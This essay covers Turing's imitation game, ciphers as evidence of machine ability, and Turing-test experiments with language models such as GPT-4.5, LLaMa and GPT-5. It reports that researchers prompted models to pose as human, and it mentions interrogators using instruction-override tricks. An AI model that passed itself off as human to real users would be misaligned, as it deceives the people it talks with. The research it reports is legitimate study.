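# The Turing test, code-breaking and the evidence for machine intelligence

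## Turing, ciphers and the question of machine intelligence

The Turing test is a way of judging machine intelligence by conversation. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, without seeing either, and has to say which is which. The machine does well if questioners often get the answer wrong, regardless of its inner workings. Alan Turing (1912–1954), a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, proposed the test in 1950 and called it the imitation game.

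Turing spent the Second World War breaking German ciphers, and code-breaking has become a separate kind of evidence about what machines can do. Ciphers are hard for people to break, and success is rarely disputed because a secret message either becomes readable or doesn't. Examples range from the machines that helped Britain read Enigma, the cipher machine of the German armed forces, to the AI systems that found weaknesses in modern cryptography in 2026.

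### Turing's work from 1936 to 1952

In "On Computable Numbers", a 1936 paper on mathematical logic, Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other if its tape carries a description of that machine. In *The Essential Turing*, a collection of Turing's papers with commentary, Copeland (2004) treats this design as the basis of the modern computer.

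In September 1939, Turing moved to Bletchley Park, the wartime home of Britain's code-breakers. He broke the German navy's version of Enigma and was the main designer of the bombe, a high-speed code-breaking machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Alan Turing*, he was already talking with colleagues there about machines that could play chess.

After the war, Turing joined the National Physical Laboratory in London to design an electronic computer. His lecture on that computer to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 is the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. His 1948 report for the laboratory, "Intelligent Machinery", described ways to train a machine somewhat as one teaches a child and listed cryptography among the subjects to try it on. Neither text was published in his lifetime, according to *The Turing Test, 1950*,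 a page on The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook by his biographer Andrew Hodges.

The first of these ideas to reach print was the imitation game, which Turing (1950) proposed in a philosophy journal as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" His paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, also answered a long list of objections. In a BBC radio broadcast in May 1951, Turing argued that it was not altogether unreasonable to call digital computers brains. In a second broadcast, in January 1952, he discussed thinking machines with the mathematician Max Newman, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The scripts of both broadcasts survive, but no recordings do.

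Turing observed that people had seen thousands of machines, each "designed for a very limited purpose", and had concluded that machines must always be like that. The digital computer is a counterexample because it is universal. Leaving speed aside, one computer with enough storage can carry out any computing process, given a fresh program for each. But each program can still be narrow. A chess program does not learn to translate Russian because the computer running it could also run a translation program. The universality of computers therefore does not imply general capability, meaning the ability to do well at many different tasks, including ones for which nobody built or trained the system.

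Universality does support a conditional argument, which Turing gave in the 1951 broadcast. If a brain is a kind of machine, and if its behaviour can in principle be calculated, then a digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program could behave like a brain. Turing acknowledged the physicist Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum mechanics rules out any such calculation. He also thought that imitating a brain would probably need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the computer at Manchester University, where he then worked, and he agreed that nobody knew how to write the program.

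### Ciphers, keys and the cost of an attack

A cipher is a method of scrambling messages. The original message is the plaintext, the scrambled version is the ciphertext, and the key is the secret setting needed to turn the ciphertext back into the plaintext. Cipher designers normally assume that an eavesdropper knows the method and lacks only the key.

The shift cipher is one of the simplest ciphers. Each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and that number is the key. With a shift of three, "attack" becomes "dwwdfn". An alphabet of 26 letters allows 25 useful keys, because a shift of 26 brings every letter back to where it started. Someone who intercepts the message can try all 25 in a few minutes with a pencil, and unless the message is very short, only one result will be English. Trying every key is called brute-force search. It requires patience and a way to recognise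 the right answer, but no insight into the cipher.

Modern ciphers have too many keys for that approach to work. A computer stores a key as a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a 128-bit key can take 2^128 values, or roughly 340 billion billion billion billion. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so cryptographers write the work an attack takes as a power of two. An attack of 2^n operations takes about as much work as trying 2^n keys. Adding one to n doubles the work, and adding ten multiplies it by about a thousand. The notation keeps enormous numbers readable, but it can mislead newcomers about which improvements matter. Cutting an attack from 2^128 operations to 2^118 reduces the work about a thousandfold but leaves the attack impractical. The same gain from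 2^60 to 2^50 would shorten the attack from about thirteen days to about nineteen minutes on a machine that performs a trillion operations a second. Turing used the same kind of scale for computers. He gave the Manchester machine's storage capacity as 165,000 because it could be in any of about 2^165,000 different states.

The number of keys sets only an upper limit on the work needed to break a cipher. For example, a cipher may replace each letter of the alphabet with another according to a secret jumbled list. There are about 2^88 such lists, far too many to try, but puzzle-solvers break these ciphers quickly because the replacement leaves the pattern of the language intact. The most common letter in the ciphertext of an English message probably stands for E, and a three-letter word that keeps recurring is probably "the". Cryptanalysis is the practice of finding such weaknesses and using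 them to read messages without being given the key.

A readable message can therefore come from very different kinds of work. Turing discussed this difference in general terms in the 1948 report, which Copeland reprints. He considered problems of the form "find a number with such-and-such a property" and called testing the whole numbers one after another the crudest method. He wrote that this works only in the simplest cases. If the thing to find is a computer program, the number that represents it will normally lie between 2^1,000 and 2^1,000,000, and no machine will ever count that far. Yet in the same report he suggested that intellectual activity "consists mainly of various kinds of search". If that is right, searching does not count against a code-breaking machine's intelligence. The interesting questions are how it skips nearly all of the possibilities, and whether the machine or its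 designers discovered how to do so.

### What a language model is

Most AI systems that now hold conversations are language models, as are many of those that people use to work on ciphers. Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. These probabilities depend on adjustable numbers, billions of them in the larger models. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

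A model trained only this way may continue a question with more questions. Developers usually train it further on examples of good replies, and with rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program confirms are correct. Many models can also write and run computer programs, so a model given a cipher may work on the letters directly or write a program to do the search.

Nobody writes out the rules by which such a model answers, and its makers can explain only part of what the adjusted numbers do. Turing wanted his test to admit machines whose builders had used a "largely experimental" method and so could not satisfactorily describe how the machines operate. In 1947 he had already imagined a machine that changed its own instructions beyond recognition, and compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more.

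Training affects both kinds of evidence. A model that has learnt to continue human writing has in effect practised sounding like a person, which is what the imitation game rewards. Training text also includes cryptography textbooks and published accounts of how people broke particular ciphers. A model that gives a correct solution may have worked it out from the cipher or repeated something from its training text, and the solution alone often does not show which.

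### Doing a task, having a general ability, and thinking

Arguments about machine intelligence often shift between three claims that each need different evidence. The claims are that a machine did a certain task, that it has a general ability and, most boldly, that it thinks.

It is usually easy to establish that a machine did a task, such as deciphering a message or winning a game of chess, but little follows from that. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger, at Cambridge, wrote a program that shopped in an imaginary mall of eight shops. When sent for a new item, it tried shops at random and stored some of what each one stocked, so that it could later go directly to the right shop. Copeland recounts Oettinger's remark that the program could play Turing's imitation game successfully if the questioner asked only which shop sold a given item. He was right, but success in that restricted game would not be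 evidence that the program could discuss poetry.

A claim of general ability is partly a prediction about tasks that nobody has set yet, so a single success, however difficult, is weak evidence for it. People are apt to miss this because human abilities tend to come together. Someone who can break a hard cipher can certainly also read a newspaper and follow directions to the station, and will probably pick up a new card game quickly. A machine that can break the cipher won't necessarily be able to do any of these things. Turing was also wary of relying on a single success. He told an audience in 1947 that it would probably be quite easy to make a computer beat an average chess player, but that he would not consider such a victory "very significant". He wanted a machine that could learn from experience. In a talk of about 1951 he added that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do very well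 on any range of tests and still give itself away by making the same sort of mistake repeatedly and being unable to correct it.

Whether a machine thinks is partly a dispute about what "think" means. In 1949 Jefferson said that hearing of valves thinking was enough to make one "despair of language". Turing called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he continued to discuss it for years. In the 1952 broadcast he declined to define thinking, and said that asking whether a machine could pass his test was not the same as asking whether machines think, but was near enough for the purpose. He also suspected that the answer depends on the observer. In 1948 he wrote that two people may watch the same machine, and the one who has found out the rules of its behaviour will see no intelligence in it where the other does. This seems a real difficulty for the claim that machines think,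 but it does not affect the other two claims, because a cipher broken by a machine remains broken after someone explains how the machine did it.

Two inferences are meant to lead from the modest claims to the larger ones. The one Turing made famous goes from conversation to intelligence. He argued that people judge each other's intelligence by what others say and do, and that machines deserve the same treatment. Much of the argument's strength comes from the range of conversation. Turing thought that questions and answers could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", so a machine that could do only one thing, like Oettinger's shopper, would soon fail. But questioners may not cover much of that range in practice, and people may not be good at telling a mind from an imitation of one.

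Code-breaking has the opposite strengths to the Turing test as evidence of general capability. A charmed or careless judge is unlikely to affect the result, but code-breaking tests a very narrow range of abilities. It supports a claim of general capability only if whatever broke the cipher could also solve problems unlike ciphers. A machine built to attack one cipher plainly could not. A language model is a harder case because the same trained system may also draft contracts and prove theorems, which raises the question of how much breaking the cipher adds to the evidence from those tasks.

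## How the imitation game works and what Turing claimed for it

Turing's 1950 paper opens with a party game that involves no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and a third player, the interrogator (C), sits in another. The interrogator knows the other two only as X and Y, asks them questions, and must say at the end which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked how long his hair is, for example, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can also insist that she is the woman, but that gains her nothing because the man can say the same.

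A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman, and offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?" The original game therefore sets the standard. If men fool the interrogator in three games out of ten, a machine that also does so in three out of ten has done as well as a man.

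The answers are typed, ideally sent by teleprinter, so the interrogator can't judge the players by voice or appearance. Turing wanted a "fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual abilities, and saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. The players may boast about their looks or strength, but the interrogator can't ask for a demonstration.

Turing gave a few sample questions and answers. The player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. It pauses for about 30 seconds when asked to add 34957 to 70764, then answers 105621. It pauses for 15 seconds when asked for a move in a simple chess ending, then gives the move that checkmates.

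The sum is wrong; the correct answer is 105721. Turing didn't remark on the mistake, but he probably made it on purpose. Later in the paper he considered the objection that a machine would give itself away by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, and replied that a machine programmed for the game would introduce errors to confuse the interrogator. The 30-second pause presumably has the same purpose. Refusing to write a sonnet is also safe, because plenty of people would refuse and the interrogator learns almost nothing from it.

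Turing admitted only digital computers to the game. He had wanted to allow every kind of engineering while excluding "men born in the usual manner", but found it hard to write a rule that did both. He wrote that someone might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and that nobody would call that building a thinking machine.

### The criterion and the forecast

Turing proposed the game as a criterion for judging machines, and he set no time limit, number of interrogators or success rate for it. In the same paper he predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The figures in this prediction are easy to mistake for part of the criterion.

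Someone who guesses at random is right half the time, so Turing was predicting that interrogators would still do better than chance but be wrong in at least three games out of ten. Anyone who collected the results of enough games could still distinguish a machine that only just met the forecast from a person. Copeland notes that some commentators have reversed the figure, reporting that Turing predicted machines would fool people 70% of the time. Turing also didn't call 30% a pass mark. Whether a machine that fools interrogators 30% of the time meets his criterion depends on how often men fool interrogators in the original game, which he didn't estimate.

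Turing said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage. That is 125 megabytes, enough by his count to hold half of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 digits. He favoured the low end and supposed that most of it was used for visual memories. Hardware therefore worried him less than programming. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". (Working every day, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits.) He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

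Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This second forecast is about how people would talk, so it could come true or fail regardless of what the machines did.

Turing's predictions of when machines would succeed varied. In his 1951 broadcast he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult" to guess whether a man was answering. In the 1952 discussion Newman supposed that a machine would need a long time before it stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed, saying "at least 100 years, I should say." Copeland takes the 1952 answer to be about matching the man's score in the original game, a more substantial success than fooling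 some people for five minutes. This reading reconciles the 1952 answer with his 1950 prediction, but it is harder to reconcile with the 1951 broadcast, in which Turing seems to expect something close to the harder achievement by 2000.

### The chess version and the jury version

The first version of the game, in the 1948 report, used chess. A poor player, C, sits in one room and exchanges moves with an opponent in another. The opponent is either a second poor player or a "paper machine", a person following a written set of rules by hand, and C has to tell which. Turing wrote that C "may find it quite difficult", and that he had done a less tidy form of the experiment himself.

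In the 1952 broadcast, a jury replaced the single interrogator. The jurors, who "should not be expert about machines", question one contestant at a time, and the machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of them. They may make accusations as well as ask questions, as barristers do, and the machine may use tricks such as delaying its answers or making spelling mistakes. Each jury judges many times and sometimes questions a real man, because otherwise it could answer "machine" every time without thinking.

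Copeland prefers the three-player game of 1950. A juror who faces only one contestant and is afraid of being fooled can call every doubtful case a machine, which makes it harder for a machine to pass. This strategy doesn't help in the three-player game, because calling one player the machine means calling the other human.

Turing seems to have moved from chess to conversation because of his opponents. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that he was content with chess as a testbed until Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi raised objections between June and December 1949. Critics dismissed chess because it follows fixed rules, and they regarded the mastery of language as the real mark of thought, so on this account Turing adopted conversation as a concession to them.

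### Why Turing changed the question

Turing immediately rejected the idea of answering "Can machines think?" by first defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions follow ordinary usage, he wrote, the answer ought to come from an opinion poll, which is absurd. Ordinary usage also favoured the answer no. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes a dictionary definition current in 1950 that contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will. Anyone who accepted it would find a thinking machine close to a contradiction in terms. The imitation game gives people who disagree about these definitions something definite to argue about.

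Turing did not expect everyone to accept the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" He conceded that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem", and spent nearly half of the paper on nine objections. Two of them have lasted longer than most of the others.

One objection Turing answered is the argument from consciousness, which he took from Jefferson's 1949 lecture. Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person, so each of us would believe only in our own mind. People avoid this conclusion by adopting what he called "the polite convention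 that everyone thinks".

He then imagined the sonnet-writing machine taking an oral examination. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the sonnet's first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's jolly Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The machine replies that people mean a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep answering like this "an easy contrivance".

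This reply works against anyone who demands direct access to a machine's feelings, because nobody has direct access to other people's feelings either. But it does not show that good conversation is evidence of feeling. We can believe that other people have minds because they have brains and bodies like ours, and a computer has neither. Turing allowed that there was some mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it before answering the question about the game.

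The other objection comes from Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever "we know how to order it to perform". Turing agreed with the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree that this was a fair account of the evidence she had, but it doesn't follow that no machine could ever originate anything. To the related claim that machines never do anything really new, Turing answered that nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught.

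Turing also took up the claim that a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he had worked out what to expect in a hurried and slipshod way. He foresaw the retort that such surprises reflect credit on him and none on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes the same mental effort whether it comes from a man, a book or a machine, so the retort would count against human originality too. His answer isn't very convincing, since a thrown die can surprise people and nobody credits it with ideas.

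Turing's better argument is about learning. The teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In the 1951 broadcast he granted that a machine does only what we order it to do, but denied that we must know what our orders will lead to. A gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program produced something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. Requiring the result to be interesting rules out the roll of a die, but someone still has to decide what is interesting.

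### What kind of claim Turing was making

Commentators still disagree about how success in the game relates to thinking. The simplest view is that Turing was defining thinking as the ability to play the game well. His biographer Hodges has described the game as an operational definition. On The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, Hodges says the reasoning behind it is that machines deserve to be judged as people judge each other.

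That reasoning may be sound, but Turing was not defining thinking as success in the game. He raised the objection that the game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would fail immediately because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, so perhaps a machine could do something that "ought to be described as thinking" and still fail to pass for a man. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. If thinking meant success in the game, no thinking machine could fail, and the objection would have no force. His refusal to define thinking in the 1952 broadcast also suggests that he did not intend the game as a definition.

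Copeland concludes that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, just as breathing spontaneously is sufficient but not necessary for being alive. This fits Turing's phrase, a "criterion for 'thinking'", and his answer to the complaint about unfairness. Copeland adds that Turing needed success to be sufficient for thinking only in the actual world, so an imaginary machine too vast to build would not refute him.

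The philosopher James Moor made a weaker claim in 1976. He argued that we attribute thought to other people as part of a theory that explains what they do, and that we could come to know in the same way that a computer thinks. On his view, success in the game is inductive evidence about what goes on inside the machine. Like other evidence, it can mislead, and a later discovery about the machine could outweigh it.

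Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, argues that Moor's view does not fit what Turing said. She reports that Turing agreed when Newman remarked, in the 1952 discussion, that the test does not allow anyone to "go behind the scenes and criticise the method". In the script, however, Jefferson speaks next, and Turing only fails to object. Even if he did agree, a rule against inspecting the machine during the game doesn't stop anyone from drawing conclusions about its workings from the answers. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which he said people use to discover whether someone "really understands something" or has learnt it like a parrot. He seems there to treat the answers as evidence of what lies behind them, which leaves room for Moor's reading but doesn't establish it.

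Proudfoot's own view, which she first set out in 2013, is that intelligence lies partly in the observer's response. The usual model is colour, since on some theories being red means looking red to normal people in normal light. Similarly, she suggests, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game played in the actual world. Her main evidence is the end of the 1948 report, where Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and said that our judgement of it depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing being judged. Immediately afterwards, he introduced the chess game as "a little experiment on these lines". Her reading also explains why the score counts the interrogator's mistakes, which would be an indirect way to measure a machine's behaviour.

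Other scholars read the 1948 passage as a warning. Peter Millican thinks Turing wanted people to guard against prejudice in such judgements, and Gonçalves also gives "emotional" a negative sense. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot replies that Turing used the word in several ways. When he called an objection to machine intelligence "purely emotional", he meant that it could not be answered by argument, but she finds nothing near the phrase "emotional concept" that suggests bias. She seems right that the 1948 text permits her reading. It is harder to apply that reading to 1950, when Turing no longer used the phrase. The response her theory needs also differs from the one the game records. An interrogator could judge the machine to be the human player because it was slow, vague and bad at sums.

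Another dispute is whether the machine has to pass for a woman. When Turing first put a machine in A's place, he didn't mention any other change, so the machine might still have to imitate a woman while competing against a real one. A few pages later he gave the woman's part, B, to a man. Susan Sterrett argued in "Turing's Two Tests for Intelligence" (2000) that these are different tests. They can give different results. In the first, the machine and a man each try to pass for a woman, and we compare how often they succeed. In the second, the machine competes directly against a man who only has to be himself.

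Copeland thinks it unlikely that Turing meant the machine to impersonate a woman. He cites the later passage in the paper and two broadcasts, one from 1951 in which sex plays no part and one from 1952 in which the machine must "pretend to be a man". This is good evidence against treating the impersonation of a woman as Turing's settled test, but it doesn't show that the first version was a slip. Hodges would discard the man-and-woman game as a distraction. He argues that a man who wins it hasn't become a woman, whereas Turing's point was that imitating intelligence is as good as having it. But Turing asks whether interrogators go wrong "as often" with the machine, and without that game there is nothing to compare the machine's results with.

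Gonçalves counts four line-ups in the paper, including one in which a computer imitates another machine. Turing's example is a differential analyser, which calculates with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers, but if asked for π it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable odds, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart. Gonçalves thinks Turing kept changing the conditions because he was conducting a thought experiment, varying an imagined case to see what follows. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who heard him read passages aloud "sometimes with a giggle", remembered the paper more as propaganda than as a deep contribution to philosophy.

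The imitation game can reasonably be read as a thought experiment, since when Turing asked why nobody should try the experiment straight away, he answered that the question was about "imaginable computers". Gonçalves (2020), in *As máquinas vão pensar*, goes further and says that the game can only have been a thought experiment. But Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves reads this as a rhetorical call for research into learning machines. It may be that too, but Turing had already tried the chess version on real people, and his forecast included a time limit and a percentage, so others can check it.

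Gonçalves also holds that a machine specially prepared for the test is not a valid player, but a ban on all special preparation is hard to find in what Turing wrote. In a talk of about 1951, Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce a structure decided in advance would be "a gross form of cheating", but he was discussing how to teach a machine. Elsewhere he was more permissive. The machine that gets its sums wrong in the 1950 paper is "programmed for playing the game", and the 1952 rules allow deliberate spelling mistakes. He also never said how many interrogators to use or how to choose the human players, so anyone running the game had to decide these details.

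## What happened when the test was run

A machine's score in the imitation game depends heavily on how the organisers fill in the details Turing left open. In two experiments published in 2026, both with three players and typed conversation, interrogators picked one language model as the human in 76% of games and another in 3%.

### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitates a psychotherapist. It looks for keywords in what the user types and follows fixed rules to turn the user's words into a question. Some users credited it with understanding, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect, and its fame is better evidence of that tendency than of machine intelligence. Weizenbaum objected when people treated the program as a candidate for the Turing test.

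The Loebner Prize was an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. Its bronze medal went to the program that did best against the other programs, so it was awarded even when all the programs did poorly. The silver medal, with $25,000, was for fooling half the judges in a three-player game. The gold, with $100,000, also required a robot body. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the games lasted between 5 and 25 minutes, depending on the year, and that no program ever won silver or gold.

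In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges that it was human at an event marking the 60th anniversary of Turing's death. The organisers announced that it had passed, because they read the 30% in Turing's forecast as a pass mark. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which helped by giving the judges a reason to excuse its poor English and gaps in knowledge. At best, the event showed that Turing's forecast had come true about fourteen years late.

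### The two-party game with 1.5 million players

The largest test so far was the 2023 online game "Human or Not?". Players chatted for two minutes with either another player or one of several language models, then guessed whether they had talked to a person or a machine. More than 1.5 million people played. They guessed correctly in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games against a machine, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues report in *Who are you?* (2026).

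With that many players, luck has little effect on the percentages, but they are still hard to interpret. Someone who answers "human" whenever in doubt will be right about most people and wrong about many machines. The 60% therefore reflects both how well the machines imitated people and how willing the players were to say "human". Players could also pretend to be machines to mislead their partners. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a paper on a rival format, describes what the game measures as "short-horizon deceivability", a description that seems fair for a two-minute chat.

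A pass rate of 50% is also not the natural benchmark when there is only one player to judge. In an earlier two-party test by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, the best version of the model GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games. Real people passed in only 66%, so the model's score near 50% did not mean it had tied with them. Equal players will each win half the time only in the three-party game, where a tendency to say "human" makes no difference.

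### The three-party experiments of Jones and Bergen

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen describe experiments with two groups, 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human competing against the machine. The interrogator saw two chats side by side and had five minutes to question both players. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained for analysis. The median conversation had only eight messages, so an interrogator typically saw about four replies from each player.

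Three of the machines were the language models GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, from Meta. Each was given a prompt, a set of written instructions, before the conversation. In the basic prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. They also included the rules and some recent news. In the longer persona prompt, they added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this character after trying five prompts on seven models. The software delayed each reply according to its length, so that the machines did not answer suspiciously fast.

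The fourth machine was ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. If interrogators choose at random, any machine will win about half its games and seem to have done well. Attentive interrogators should recognise ELIZA as a machine, and they mostly did, leaving it with a win rate of 23%.

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% without it. LLaMa won 56% with the persona prompt and 38% without. The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific workers by every machine:

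| Machine | Wins against undergraduates | Wins against Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) |

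Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates may have done better because they shared a campus with the human player and could ask about things like lunch spots. Most of them still picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student.

Interrogators seldom asked the kind of question Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or about human experiences were among the least useful. Training text contains many descriptions of experiences such as being in love, which a model can imitate. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with.

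When people explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the writing, but they were most accurate when they relied on how a player handled questions or on what a player didn't know. Some correctly chose the human because that player lacked knowledge any AI would have. Knowing more about language models or using chatbots more often did not reliably make people more accurate.

### How to read the win rates

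GPT-4.5 won 111 of its 147 games with the Prolific workers, or 75.5%. If the interrogators had been guessing, it would have won 73.5 games on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of √(147 × ½ × ½), or about 6 games. The actual result is 37.5 games higher, more than six standard deviations above the average. Guesswork would produce a result that high less than once in a hundred million experiments. The 95% confidence interval, the range of win rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 68% to 82%.

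Turing's forecast was much less demanding. He expected interrogators to be right no more than 70% of the time, and these interrogators were right in 36 of 147 games, or 24%. The model needed only 45 wins to meet the forecast. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also met it overall with the basic prompt, although the undergraduates could tell both models from people at a rate better than chance. ELIZA was only two wins short of the forecast among the Prolific workers.

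Under the stricter standard usually used today, a machine passes only if interrogators cannot tell it from a person. This is hard to prove, because a statistical test can fail to detect a difference that exists. LLaMa with the persona prompt won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates, which is compatible with a true win rate of about 36% to 55%. The undergraduates may have been guessing, or they may have been able to pick the human in up to 64% of games. Running fewer games widens this range, so counting "no significant difference from chance" as a pass makes the test easier to pass when there is less evidence.

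ELIZA's poor score partly resolves this worry, since it shows that the interrogators were not clicking at random. But interrogators who can spot a crude imitation may still miss a subtle difference. A better approach is to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then run enough games to rule out anything larger. An experimenter needs about 385 games to show with 95% confidence that a win rate lies between 45% and 55%, and even that many are enough only if the machine wins almost exactly half.

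GPT-4.5 avoids the problem because it won too often for the result to be a tie, but this raises another. Its interrogators were telling the two players apart and mislabelling them. Anyone who knew this could reverse every verdict and be right about three times in four. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one person would probably beat another in the same way. They add that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. That would be easy to test, and the result would show how much of the model's lead came from the character.

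### Longer games and a test the model failed

Five minutes is a short time to question two players, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new Prolific workers. Because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%).

We can't isolate the effect of the extra time from GPT-5's score, because the model changed as well. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison, and both won about ten percentage points less often than they had in five-minute tests against Prolific workers. Either drop alone could be luck, but together they suggest that more time helps interrogators somewhat, though not enough to let them reliably pick the person over LLaMa.

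Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and got a very different result. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 37 interrogators each questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and 36 identified the machine correctly. The games lasted 14 minutes on average, and only four ended within five minutes.

The same team also ran the game between a man and a woman, the comparison Turing proposed and other experimenters had left out. Interrogators were right in only 16 of the 37 games, so the men won 57%. This does not differ significantly from chance, which gives some support to the common practice of using 50% as the benchmark. GPT-4-Turbo won only one of its 37 games, so it clearly failed on Turing's own comparison.

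Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature, and suspect that shorter time limits produced the better scores in other experiments. But the experiments also differed in several other ways. Temtsin's team tested GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5, and chose it over GPT-4 because it was cheaper. Their prompt asked for both formal language and frequent grammatical errors, an unusual combination for a student chatting. It also told the model to wait before answering, which a language model can't do just by producing text. Their interrogators sat in a supervised laboratory, had practised with the software, and played once each, whereas the Californian experiments took place online and used each interrogator several times.

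I think the prompt and the model are the more likely explanation for the New Zealand result. GPT-4o, the closest match among the machines Jones and Bergen tested, won only about a fifth of its five-minute games with the basic prompt. A weak performance by one model with one prompt is poor evidence about other models. In UC San Diego's press release about the paper, *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people, but the New Zealand prompt didn't achieve that.

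A Finnish experiment suggests that the time limit matters even less. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026, in Finnish and with no time limit. They expected it to fail, because training text contains much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish. They gave the model the same description of the experiment that human participants received and had it write its own prompt, rather than writing a character for it themselves. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human player's answers.

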